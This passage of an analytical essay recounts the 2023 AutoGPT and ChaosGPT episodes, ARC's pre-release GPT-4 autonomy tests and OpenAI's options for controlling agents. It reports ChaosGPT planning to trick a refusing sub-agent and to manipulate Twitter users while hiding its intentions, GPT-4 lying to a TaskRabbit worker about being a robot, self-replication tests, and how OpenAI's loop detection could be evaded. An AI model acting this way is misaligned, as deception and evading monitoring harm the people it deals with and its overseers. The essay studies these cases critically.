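According to the *Usage* page of Auto-GPT's documentation, a user who was unsure could type `S` to turn on self-feedback mode, but that check came from a language model rather than a person who understood the command.

Security researchers found weaknesses in AutoGPT in 2023. The README recommended using a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one, for tasks that needed high security.

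The approval prompt was a few lines of Python in a program that anyone could edit. Builders who rewrote AutoGPT could also make the prompt easier to skip. A TypeScript version on npm, *auto-gpt-ts*, has a command for starting in continuous mode and a `shouldContinue` function that builders can replace with their own.

The prompt was still useful as a default because it covered first-time users, who were the least likely to know what the agent might do. OpenAI later advised builders to have users confirm actions with real-world effects. But the prompt could only protect users who left it on and paid attention to it.

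### Too autonomous, or not autonomous enough

Piltch wrote that AutoGPT might be too autonomous to be useful, even though by default it paused for the user's approval at every step. It never prompted users for information. Piltch could type a correction at the approval prompt, but he had to notice for himself that the model needed one.

Other people wanted fewer interruptions. Richards had presented AutoGPT as an attempt to make GPT-4 "into a fully autonomous AI" in a 30 March tweet reproduced by Know Your Meme, and the project's GitHub page described it similarly. Much of the appeal was that users could set a goal and leave the program to run. Someone who had to approve each web search for 42 minutes might save little effort over doing the searches themselves.

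The two complaints are compatible, since a user may well want an agent to ask more about the goal and less about each search. Stevenic's `ask` command met the first need. AutoGPT's settings did little for the second, because users could approve commands one at a time, in batches or not at all, but could not allow every search and still be asked before the agent tweeted or deleted files. Later agents have finer controls, such as IBM's separate permissions for reading, editing and running commands. Even so, a user in *How to Automate Command execution*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, complains of having to approve the creation of a folder.

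### ChaosGPT

The best-known run in continuous mode appeared on YouTube on 5 April 2023, six days after Richards posted his demonstration, under the title "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* identifies its creator only as an anonymous programmer. According to Know Your Meme, the video's description called ChaosGPT a modified version of AutoGPT that used OpenAI's official API. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* says the model was GPT-3.5.

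The programmer named the agent and described it as a "Destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". A forum post titled *ChaosGPT* lists the agent's five goals: wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation and live forever. According to the post, the program did everything else in the session by itself.

According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the model then wrote that it should find the most destructive weapons available to humans, and the program searched Google for "most destructive weapons". The model picked out the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, from a news article. Next, it proposed a tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

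Later, the program started a GPT-3.5 sub-agent to do more research on weapons. The sub-agent replied that it was focused only on peace. The main model wrote a plan to deceive the sub-agent into ignoring its programming. The plan did not work, and the program went back to searching Google.

The model also reasoned that it needed more power and could get it by manipulating people on Twitter. The Decoder reports that it planned to do so within the law. That limit probably came from AutoGPT's standard prompt, which instructed every agent to avoid legal complications. Twitter may have come up because `send_tweet` was among AutoGPT's commands. GPT-4 had also planned to tweet when stevenic asked it for a story about flowers.

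ChaosGPT's first tweet was a question about what would happen if it got hold of a Tsar Bomba. Its second was a call to eliminate human beings, "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence". When Vice first reported on the experiment, these two tweets were its only effect on the world, and the account had 19 followers.

A second video followed within a week. In it, the model wrote that it would prioritise the more achievable goals and begin with manipulation. Its plan was to answer comments on its tweets and research how to influence people. It wrote that Twitter would let it conceal its true intentions, but the account then tweeted that the masses were easily swayed and added the hashtags #Domination and #Control. It told one user that humanity was doomed and promised another a reward under its rule.

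The account had about 2,600 followers by the time of Vice's second article and 9,778 by mid-April, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. This growth is poor evidence that ChaosGPT was persuasive, because press coverage had begun within two days of the first video and many people probably followed the account because they found it funny or alarming. The video had more than 119,000 views in a week. These reports cover only about the first ten days. They describe no physical harm and do not record how the account ended.

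### The record and the headlines

IFLScience reported that an AI program was trying to destroy humanity "right now, as you read this". This accurately described the goal the programmer had typed, but it could easily mislead readers about what the program could do. The headline of Vice's second article repeated the model's line about controlling humanity, but the article said "we do not currently have much to fear". It noted that ChaosGPT could write, tweet and search Google but could not collect weapons.

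Some research papers also made the episode sound more serious than press accounts of the video do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) states that the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters" and that ChaosGPT compiled research on nuclear weapons. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023) states that ChaosGPT circumvented safety barriers. The reported research consisted of web searches and facts from a news article about a famous bomb. The only refusal Vice describes came from the sub-agent, and the main model failed to get around it. The main model did accept a role that it might have refused if asked directly to help kill everyone, which was a weaker failure of OpenAI's training than a bypassed filter would have been.

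The video was also a demonstration rather than a neutral log, because the programmer had modified AutoGPT and decided what to publish. On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, a reply to the post *“GPT agents” are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?* called it a mistake to compare people's reaction to AutoGPT with the story of an 1895 film audience who supposedly ran from the cinema because they mistook an approaching train on screen for a real one. The comparison implied that people likewise knew too little about agents to tell ChaosGPT from one that might succeed.

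### Harmless, or a warning

ChaosGPT had an extreme goal, internet access and no approval prompt, and it produced tweets. This can be taken as evidence that agents of this kind were harmless, but the result applies only to that model with those commands. Even an agent that can only write and publish can hurt someone, as in the later case described in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, agreed in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons. But it saw the episode as an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which an action that many people could take alone happens as soon as one of them chooses to, even if the others hold back. If someone builds an AI that can cause severe harm, the Center argued, "it only takes one person to ask it to cause that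 harm".

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that each of $N$ users, independently of the others, gives an agent a destructive goal with probability $q$. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N.$$

If one user in 100,000 is inclined to do it, the chance of finding at least one such person among 100,000 users is about 63%. AgentGPT's builders claimed that many users in their first week. With a million users, the chance is above 99.99%.

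ChaosGPT is weaker evidence about people's intentions than this argument needs. Its maker may have been joking or making a point, and may have typed those goals only because the agent was so unlikely to achieve them. Nakajima had told his own prototype to make as many paper clips as possible, and nobody thinks he wanted the world to end. People might be more careful with an agent that could succeed, but that caution would depend on every user judging the agent's abilities correctly, and it would not deter anyone who seriously wanted to achieve such goals.

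The two interpretations are compatible because the first is about what the agent could do in April 2023 and the second is about what people will ask an agent to do. On the second point, the episode showed that someone would assign a destructive goal within days of being able to, whatever their reasons.

Keeping the approval prompt on would probably have changed little, because the programmer wanted to see what ChaosGPT would do and could have typed `y` before every search and tweet. An approval prompt lets users block actions they don't want, but it doesn't protect other people when the user approves of what the agent is doing. Stopping such a user requires someone else who can refuse, and in Vice's account of the video, the only refusal came from a model that OpenAI had trained.

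## What OpenAI could control and what it did

OpenAI could restrict agents by training its models to refuse requests, setting the terms and price of access, and deciding how long each model stayed available. It knew before releasing GPT-4 that the model could run in a loop, because it had let an outside group test this.

### The loop test before release

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for testing. ARC is a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR. OpenAI described the tests in the GPT-4 system card, a safety document attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

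To test whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help, ARC connected it to "a simple read-execute-print loop", a program that read the model's output, ran any code in it and returned the result. The model could also reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust, given a rented server to run on, a little money and an account with a language-model API.

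The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible high-level plans and hiding traces on the server. Another was getting people to do small jobs through TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

In the famous TaskRabbit job, the model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. When ARC prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. However, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a researcher prompted the model before it chose to hire someone, and ARC's fuller report describes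 heavy human scaffolding.

ARC never had access to the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for these tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the final version had a longer context and solved some problems better, and that weaknesses in those areas had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge its capabilities reliably, but it released GPT-4 before ARC had done so.

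Later tests of newer models gave mixed results. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, given suitable tools, scored 0% on replication tasks in 100 trials, though it completed some substeps. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could already copy themselves. The results come from different systems, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to generalise from one failed test.

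### What OpenAI expected builders to do

OpenAI saw another loop besides ARC's before it released GPT-4. One of its outside testers gave an early version of the model a set of chemistry tools: a literature search, a molecule search, a check on whether a supplier sold a compound, and a planner for making one. The prompt used the same cycle of thought, action and observation as ReAct. Starting from a leukemia drug, the system found similar chemicals that were for sale, and the tester ordered one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the parcel arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not say why. It noted that someone could use the same method to find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

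OpenAI knew that a few ordinary tools could let GPT-4 do things it could not do in a chat, and it expected builders to find this out. It wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that applications built on the model would "often solve more complex tasks than the model on its own". It also advised other developers to plan for capability jumps "in the wild", since new prompting methods could make the same model more capable after release.

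OpenAI also considered delaying GPT-4's launch for longer. It asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up a race between AI companies, and they predicted that waiting another six months, or publicising GPT-4 less, would slow that race. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it launched GPT-4 without the additional delay.

ARC had tested whether GPT-4 could escape human control, which is a very demanding standard. A program that cannot do this can still delete a user's files or post something harmful. The negative result gave OpenAI a reason to release the model, but it did not show what would happen when thousands of people gave the model their own commands.

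### The description that inspired AutoGPT

Richards got the idea for AutoGPT partly from OpenAI's account of these tests. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* reports that the description in the system card inspired him, and cites a written exchange with him.

The system card could have influenced AutoGPT, since OpenAI published it on 14 March and Richards created his repository two days later. The designs are also similar. ARC's loop could run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself, and AutoGPT had commands for running Python, a "thoughts" field and sub-agents. AutoGPT's early README mentioned increasing net worth, which resembles ARC's question about whether the program could make more money, though Richards may have had other reasons for choosing a business.

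OpenAI described ARC's loop in a two-sentence footnote without code, but a competent programmer didn't need code to build it. ARC Evals thought a project like AutoGPT would probably have appeared soon anyway, because LangChain had developed its own software earlier and independently. Nakajima also developed BabyAGI separately, which supports that view. Still, ARC Evals took the risk seriously enough to withhold complete transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses from its next study.

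### Reviewing applications before launch

OpenAI used to check applications built with its models before they launched. It ended these checks in stages, dropping the last part four months before GPT-4 came out. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) records most of the stages, and a printout of *Usage policies* (2025) confirms the later ones.

| Date | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2021 | Clarified that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators |
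| 12 March 2021 | Added detailed requirements for particular kinds of application |
| 18 November 2021 | Removed the waitlist for GPT-3 |
| 9 March 2022 | Reorganised its guidelines as "App Review" |
| 25 October 2022 | Let builders launch without waiting for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Stopped requiring builders to register applications |
| 15 February 2023 | Combined its rules on uses and content into one policy |
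| 10 January 2024 | Made the policy clearer and more specific to each service |

OpenAI (2021) said its progress with safeguards had made it possible to remove the waitlist for GPT-3. It could still review applications before they launched and monitor them for misuse, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021).

By the end, OpenAI's app review was light. Builders filled in a registration form with a description of about two sentences and a link to a screen recording of under two minutes. They could launch as soon as they submitted it, as long as they followed the policies and sent end-user IDs, labels showing which of an application's users made each request. The form most likely dates from the two weeks between the October and November changes. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one user called the new system "a sort of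 self-assessment".

Then OpenAI stopped asking for registration and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring. It argued that this would prevent misuse more effectively while "reducing up-front friction for developers". A user copied the passage into *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

The older process might have stopped AutoGPT. The program's `send_tweet` command would have been hard to reconcile with the 2021 rule on tweet generators, and a reviewer who had to judge an application by its use would have had trouble judging one that pursued any goal the user typed. AgentGPT, a hosted service with one set of builders, would have fitted the process fairly well.

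But Richards was giving away code, and each person who ran it used their own API key. OpenAI would have had to treat every one of them as someone launching an application, or persuade Richards to register a program he did not host. People could also have run their copies without telling anyone, so a review rule would probably have served mainly to give OpenAI clear grounds for suspending people who did.

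OpenAI has since brought back approval requirements for a different group. Its *We're updating our Usage Policies* applies them to "model-access intermediaries" from 20 November 2026. The term probably means businesses that give other people access to OpenAI's models, which would describe AgentGPT better than someone running AutoGPT at home.

### What the usage policies prohibited

When AutoGPT appeared, OpenAI's policy banned certain purposes, including malware, fraud, political campaigning, hateful or violent content, tailored legal or financial advice under some conditions, and activity with a high risk of physical or economic harm. The list did not include loops, unattended operation or programs that choose their own next action.

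A user could therefore leave AutoGPT comparing headphones all night without breaking any rule on that list. A ChaosGPT tweet calling for the elimination of human beings plausibly broke the rule against hateful or violent content, but it would have broken the same rule if a person had asked for the text in a chat and posted it by hand.

The change log for OpenAI's usage policies has no entry between 15 February 2023 and 10 January 2024, so OpenAI recorded no policy change in response to AutoGPT, BabyAGI or ChaosGPT when they appeared or in the following nine months.

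OpenAI did revise its terms of service, a separate document, in November 2023. *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023) lists a new ban on using output for decisions with a legal or material effect on a person, such as those about credit or employment. The ban would cover both an agent that rejected job applicants and a person who copied the rejection out of ChatGPT, so it was still a rule about what output was used for.

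### The waitlist, the limits and the price

OpenAI controlled who could use GPT-4. At launch, people had to join a waitlist for the GPT-4 API, and OpenAI invited them gradually. It opened the model to all paying API customers on 6 July 2023, nearly four months after release.

The waitlist for the GPT-4 API probably limited the 2023 agents more than any other decision OpenAI made, because users without an invitation had to run AutoGPT on GPT-3.5, which did much worse. But OpenAI said it invited users gradually to balance demand with its computing capacity. GPT-3.5 had no waitlist, so anyone with an API key could still run AutoGPT.

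Rate limits were too high to matter much to a single agent. At launch, an account could send GPT-4 up to 200 requests and 40,000 tokens a minute. Suppose AutoGPT makes a call every 30 seconds and each call uses 7,500 tokens, including input and output. It then uses 15,000 tokens a minute, so one account could run two agents continuously without reaching the limit. OpenAI could have set the limit low enough to interrupt them, but that would also have interrupted a small chat service with three people typing at once.

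Price was a tighter limit. A call of that size cost about $0.24, so one agent running continuously would cost about $29 an hour. It would reach a monthly ceiling of $120 in a little over four hours. Ceilings like that protected users from surprise bills, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to keep one in place for a customer willing to spend more. AgentGPT's bill had reached about $1,000 a day by June 2023, so OpenAI had evidently let AgentGPT's builders spend that much.

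OpenAI then made loops cheaper. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, still gives the price of a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 with room for about 16,000 tokens: $3 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. The 50-step run that cost $12 on GPT-4 would have cost

$$50 \times (0.007 \times \$3 + 0.0005 \times \$4) = \$1.15.$$

GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced that November at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, cut the cost of the same run to $4.25 at roughly GPT-4's quality. Because an agent resends its history at every step, its users gained more from cheaper input than most customers did, though nothing suggests that OpenAI cut its prices with agents in mind.

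### What a loop looks like to OpenAI

To enforce a rule against unattended loops, OpenAI would have had to detect them, but it received each request separately and could not see what happened on the user's computer between requests.

| Sign in the traffic | Why it suggests an agent | Why it might not be one |
|---|---|---|
| Every request ends with the same sentence | AutoGPT added a fixed question to each prompt | Many programs use a template, and a user can reword it |
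| Each request contains the previous reply | The program is feeding results back | Chat applications also resend the conversation |
| Replies contain names such as `write_to_file` | The model is choosing commands | The program may only display them |
| Calls follow one another at once for hours | Nobody seems to be reading in between | A company may be summarising 10,000 documents |

Several of these signs together would have identified an unmodified copy of AutoGPT with near certainty. In April 2023, OpenAI could have blocked most copies by searching for one sentence, but the block would have lasted only a few days before the builders changed that sentence.

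After that, OpenAI would have needed a statistical detector, and rare targets make such detectors unreliable. Suppose that 1 account in 1,000 runs an agent, and that a detector catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The chance that a flagged account really runs an agent is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%.$$

About ten of every eleven flagged customers would not be running agents. These rates are invented, but any realistic error rate would cause the same problem as long as agents are a small part of the traffic.

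It was even harder for OpenAI to tell whether a person had approved each command, which mattered most for safety. AutoGPT's approval prompt ran on the user's machine, and if the user typed `y`, the next request looked much the same as it would have in continuous mode. Long, irregular gaps between calls might mean that someone was reading or that a web page was slow to load.

### Suspending accounts

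OpenAI could act more easily on content because it had access to the text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the process. Automated classifiers flagged text that might break OpenAI's policies, and human reviewers checked that the classifiers were working properly. Users who repeatedly sent such text could be warned, temporarily suspended or, in severe cases, banned. OpenAI also investigated unusual patterns in API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse.

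ChaosGPT should have been a fairly easy case, because every prompt to the main model included the goal of destroying humanity. A classifier might still have taken it for fiction. OpenAI gave the example of "I will kill you", which is unacceptable in a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story.

When OpenAI suspends a key, everything that depends on it stops. An AutoGPT key usually served one person, while the key behind AgentGPT's free service served every visitor who didn't supply their own, so OpenAI had far more power over hosts than over people running code at home. Hosts that asked visitors for their own keys avoided this problem, but OpenAI's customers were unsure whether it allowed them to do so. One user wrote in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* that they still had no definitive answer.

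OpenAI is not publicly known to have acted against AutoGPT, BabyAGI or AgentGPT, for example by blocking their prompts, suspending their builders or asking for changes to their code. It does not usually announce suspensions, so it may have banned some individual users for what they did with an agent without this becoming public.

### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training had the widest reach because it applied to every copy of every program, whether or not anyone had found that copy. OpenAI paid people to write good answers and to rank the model's answers. It trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-4 to give answers that the second model would score highly. For sensitive requests, OpenAI added a GPT-4 classifier that followed a written rubric to reward GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones.

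In one of OpenAI's examples, an early version of GPT-4 named websites when asked where to find unlicensed guns online, while the launched version declined to answer. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content the company did not allow.

Many copies of AutoGPT, as well as ChaosGPT, ran on GPT-3.5. Users who were short of money or still on the GPT-4 waitlist got this model, which was less capable than GPT-4 and had weaker refusals. OpenAI warned in the GPT-4 system card that people could get around GPT-4's refusals too, for example with a hostile system message, the part of a request in which a builder tells the model what role to play. ChaosGPT's "destructive, power-hungry" character was an instruction of this kind.

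Loops also weaken refusals in a way that chats do not, because a builder can give the harmful goal to one planning call and send each step as a separate request. On its own, a step such as searching for a company's address gives the model no reason to refuse.

OpenAI was training GPT-4 to refuse certain content. Training it to refuse to act unattended would have been much harder, because the model had no more information about the approval prompt than OpenAI did. OpenAI might have trained it to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but any program could have replied "confirmed" automatically. OpenAI also pointed out that changes to the model affect all its uses, so customers with a good reason to automate would have received the same requests for confirmation.

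### What OpenAI said and sold in 2023

The best-known remark from OpenAI was a post on 2 April by Andrej Karpathy, who, Analytics India Magazine noted, had recently returned to the company. He called AutoGPTs the next frontier and told builders to "define the cognitive loop" and to "page data in and out of context window", as quoted in Everyday AI. He was posting under his own name, but Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* took his comment as a sign that the projects had caught the imagination of leading figures in AI.

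On 23 March, a week before Richards posted his demonstration, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web and run code, at first for a small group. In June, the OpenAI researcher Lilian Weng published her survey of agents, which presented AutoGPT and BabyAGI as inspiring examples but also described their limits.

On 13 June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its API. A builder could now send the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it needed. If calling one of them would help, the model could return the function's name and arguments in JSON. The builder's code then ran the function and sent back the result, and the model continued. AutoGPT had built the same cycle from prompt text and code that repaired malformed output, but OpenAI had now trained its models to produce the format.

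OpenAI advised builders to include a confirmation step before actions with real-world effects, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. It also warned them that text from an untrusted tool could contain instructions that misled the model. But the confirmation step would run in the builder's code, where OpenAI could not require it or check for it.

In November, OpenAI released the Assistants API, which it presented as a way to build agent-like features into other software. The API stored each conversation on OpenAI's servers, shortened it to fit the context window, searched the builder's files and ran Python in an isolated environment. In April, hobbyists had needed separate code for most of this.

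The Assistants API also gave OpenAI a better view of agents. When the conversation and some of the tools were on its own servers, OpenAI could see a whole run instead of a series of unconnected requests. Functions that the builder supplied still ran elsewhere, and builders who did not want the service could keep using the ordinary API.

In December 2023, Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. This white paper was the company's first long treatment of the subject. It divides responsibility among the developer of the model, the party that deploys the system and the user, and discusses seven practices:

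- testing whether an agent is suitable for the task
- limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them
- giving it sensible default behaviour
- making its activity readable to the user
- monitoring it automatically
- making it possible to trace an agent to someone responsible
- making sure that someone can always shut it down

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" suggested several practices that AutoGPT already followed. AutoGPT displayed its thoughts, asked for approval by default and stopped when the user pressed Ctrl+C. The paper offered the practices for discussion and left many questions open. It did not make the practices conditions for using the API.

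### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

The other large developers did much the same. Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4 but gave access to its API mainly on request, which kept most hobbyists from using it in April 2023. In November it began testing tool use with Claude 2.1. Google's Gemini Pro API supported function calling when it opened that December.

Microsoft was closest to the hobbyists. It owned GitHub, which hosted AutoGPT's code, and sold OpenAI's models through Azure. Its researchers had helped write HuggingGPT, and later in 2023 they released AutoGen, an open-source library for building multi-agent systems. None of these companies is known to have aimed a restriction at AutoGPT or BabyAGI. Anthropic's limits on access applied to everyone but had some of the same effect.

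### Tolerance, encouragement and inability

OpenAI could not remove code from GitHub or from people's computers, tell from an API call whether a person had approved the last command, or keep finding loops whose builders were trying to hide them.

But in April 2023 hardly anyone was hiding these programs from OpenAI. Thousands of copies sent it the same sentences, AgentGPT ran a public website on an API key that OpenAI could have revoked, and the builders gave interviews. OpenAI could have made the programs much less convenient within a day and, as far as is known, chose not to. A lasting ban would have failed, but that does not fully explain why OpenAI never tried one.

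Later in the year, OpenAI went beyond tolerating agents and encouraged them, training its models to call functions and building a service to store their conversations. AutoGPT may have had little to do with those decisions, since OpenAI had announced plugins before most people had heard of the program and was already preparing to enter the market that the hobbyists had reached.

OpenAI's motives are harder to establish. It earned money from every step an agent took, useful or not. It also knew that ARC had found GPT-4 bad at acting alone, which AutoGPT's users were confirming every day. Either the revenue or the finding could explain why OpenAI tolerated the agents. It might also have been worried about them but let them run to learn from them, and it had listed "learning from deployment" among its reasons for releasing GPT-4.

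### GPT-4 leaves the API

OpenAI's strongest measure was to stop selling the model, which it eventually did, slowly and for reasons unrelated to the agents. According to OpenAI's list, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 was due to shut down on 26 March 2026. On 22 April it gave notice that the June 2023 version, and the general name `gpt-4`, would follow on 23 October. It wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for customers to choose a model.

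The shutdown seems to have gone ahead on time. *OpenAI API models*, an independent tracker on endoflife.date, lists GPT-4 as ended on 23 October 2026, and by 18 November OpenAI no longer included it among upcoming shutdowns. Once a model has ended, the standard API no longer accepts requests for it. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and the tracker does not cover other companies' platforms, so a few copies of GPT-4 may still be running.

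OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it reserves the right to act faster for safety reasons. It could have withdrawn GPT-4 on an emergency basis in 2023, but that would have cut off every other GPT-4 customer on the same day.

Some customers were angry about the 2026 shutdowns even though OpenAI had given notice. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one complained that OpenAI was removing models that countless people had depended on for years. Another planned to switch to Mistral, a French developer, or to Chinese or open-source models. In April 2023, by contrast, builders had no comparable substitute for GPT-4.

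The name `gpt-3.5-turbo` was due to stop working on the same day as `gpt-4`, so a copy of AutoGPT left untouched since spring 2023 would have lost both of its models at once. To get it running again, the owner would have had to enter a newer model's name in the settings file and perhaps fix a few lines of code. OpenAI suggested replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

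## What safety researchers concluded at the time

AI safety researchers made their main arguments about AutoGPT in 2023, some within weeks of Richards's demonstration and before anyone had tested the agents properly. The debate had lasted more than three years by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4.

### A model sold for answers becomes an agent

An older proposal for keeping advanced AI safe was to build tools instead of agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested it in 2011, and Gwern quotes his explanation in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky described a tool as software that calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays the answer, as Google Maps does when it shows a driver a good route. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation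 from the action and leave the action out.

If choosing an action can be separated from carrying it out, someone else can add the second step back. In AutoGPT, GPT-4 chose a command and Richards's Python code ran it.

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd (2023) wrote that he had expected programs that prompt themselves, but was surprised by how easy GPT-4 made them to write. "Anyone can spawn a dumb AGI", he wrote, and use it to manage their social media or try to destroy humanity. He expected these agents to improve with every new model, and thought the world would eventually need very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption. He said he was unsure of his predictions.

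Unlike Herd, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *On AutoGPT* whether developers should refrain from building agents. His "Plan A" was for AI systems not to be agents, which could work only if nobody wrapped code around them to turn them into agents. "We've checked with actual humans about the possibility of kindly not doing that", he wrote, and it had not gone well.

The argument also depends on people having a reason to build agents, and Gwern had already offered an economic one. His essay is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but this point also applies to looped chat models. If a person takes up a fraction $h$ of the time a job needs, no improvement to the machine can make the job more than $1/h$ times faster. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program, so with the overseer in place the program can never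 run more than twice as fast.

Waiting for the user's approval takes up a larger share of each step as models get faster. If AutoGPT's model takes 30 seconds to reply and the user takes 20 seconds to approve the command, removing the approval cuts each step from 50 seconds to 30. If a later model replies in 3 seconds, removing the approval cuts the step from 23 seconds to 3, which makes the agent nearly eight times faster.

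Gwern's economic argument made an exception for agents that are considerably worse than tools, and AutoGPT was worse than ChatGPT for most purposes, so the argument explains 2023 rather poorly. People built agents before there was much money in it, out of curiosity or in the hope that the programs would soon improve. That makes it even harder to believe that everyone would have held back from building them.

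A developer's choice could still matter a great deal, because it affects how good the agents are. Builders turned GPT-4 into an agent without OpenAI's help, but it was a bad one. A later reviewer of the post, apparently Herd himself, wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than he expected. He had assumed that models would reason well step by step when a program prompted them to, but this took specialised training, as in OpenAI's o1. Agents also had trouble reading web pages until developers gave their models vision. Asked whether agents had changed the landscape, he wrote "I'm not sure", but still thought they were likely to become the first dangerous AGIs.

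Developers supplied both of those improvements and might have chosen not to, but they face economic pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk, argues that AI companies are trying to make their models agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent anyway. So one developer's restraint could not have prevented agents, but restraint by all the leading developers might have kept them weak for longer.

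### Weak agents as an early warning

Zvi drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same premise. He argued that if people are certain to turn models into agents, it is better for them to start while the models are weak.

He wanted to avoid what he called an "agent overhang", in which everyone uses language models only to answer questions until some future model is far better than humans at a wide range of tasks. The first person to put that model in a loop would then create a highly capable agent, and nobody would have experience dealing with one. If builders put each model in a loop as it comes out, agents improve gradually, and the trouble they cause at one stage can act as a "fire alarm" before the next.

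The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* considered speeding up research on agents while slowing work on models that only plan and forecast. In another forum thread, *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, a commenter hoped that agents made from API calls would cause a disaster small enough to contain, which would push governments to take the larger risk seriously. The commenter thought the first disaster from some other kind of AI might be too big to learn from.

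Zvi preferred experiments. He proposed telling an agent to collect as much gold as possible in an online game where the best way to do that was to take over, to see whether it would try. He noted that a sufficiently persuasive agent might manipulate the human players and get out of the game, so the test would be safe only with weak models.

The worry about all this is that people may learn the wrong lesson. If hundreds of thousands of people see agents fail harmlessly, they may conclude that agents are harmless. Let $D$ be the claim that agents built on much stronger models will be dangerous, and $F$ the fact that the agents of 2023 failed without doing much damage. By Bayes' rule,

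$$\frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(\text{not } D \mid F)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(F \mid \text{not } D)}.$$

GPT-4 was too weak to do much harm in a loop whether or not $D$ is true, so both probabilities in the last fraction are close to 1. If they are 0.95 and 0.99, someone who began with a 50% belief in $D$ should lower it only to 49%, which is too small a change to justify complacency.

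Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, suggested that the ultimate test of an agent was whether it could make money. Zvi asked whether anyone would commit in advance to worrying if an agent made a profit on its own, with no severe limit on the amount, and if not, what would worry them. A reader replied that it would depend on the method, since an agent that made money by spotting small price differences would be only a little alarming, but one that did so by manipulating people would be very alarming.

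Yet Zvi expected people to respond poorly. He predicted that testers would find abilities that everyone had previously agreed should prevent a model's release, and that the company would add some safeguards, relax its criteria and release the model anyway. He also thought many people would dismiss an agent's takeover of a game world as the result of an unfair test. If he was right, nobody would act on the warnings from early agents, and the only remaining benefit would be what builders and developers learned from using them. OpenAI recorded no change to its usage policies for nine months after AutoGPT appeared, which is consistent with either complacency or the absence of a clear warning.

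The writer Sarah Constantin, whose essay Zvi discusses at length, raised a different doubt. She thought a dangerous AI would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that stayed the same when its picture of the world changed. She did not expect AI to have either in the 2020s and thought it unlikely in the 2030s. If dangerous agents will be so different from AutoGPT, its behaviour is weak evidence of how they will behave. Zvi agreed that AutoGPT lacked steady goals and called this a possibly fatal weakness, but he expected people across the internet to fix it through years of tinkering. He thought better models would bring an understanding of cause and effect.

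Early agents serve as warnings, but they also give builders practice at making better ones. Herd called easily built agents "terrible news for capabilities" for this reason. Zvi could reply that builders would get the practice anyway, as the separate work of Richards and Nakajima suggests.

### Plans written in English

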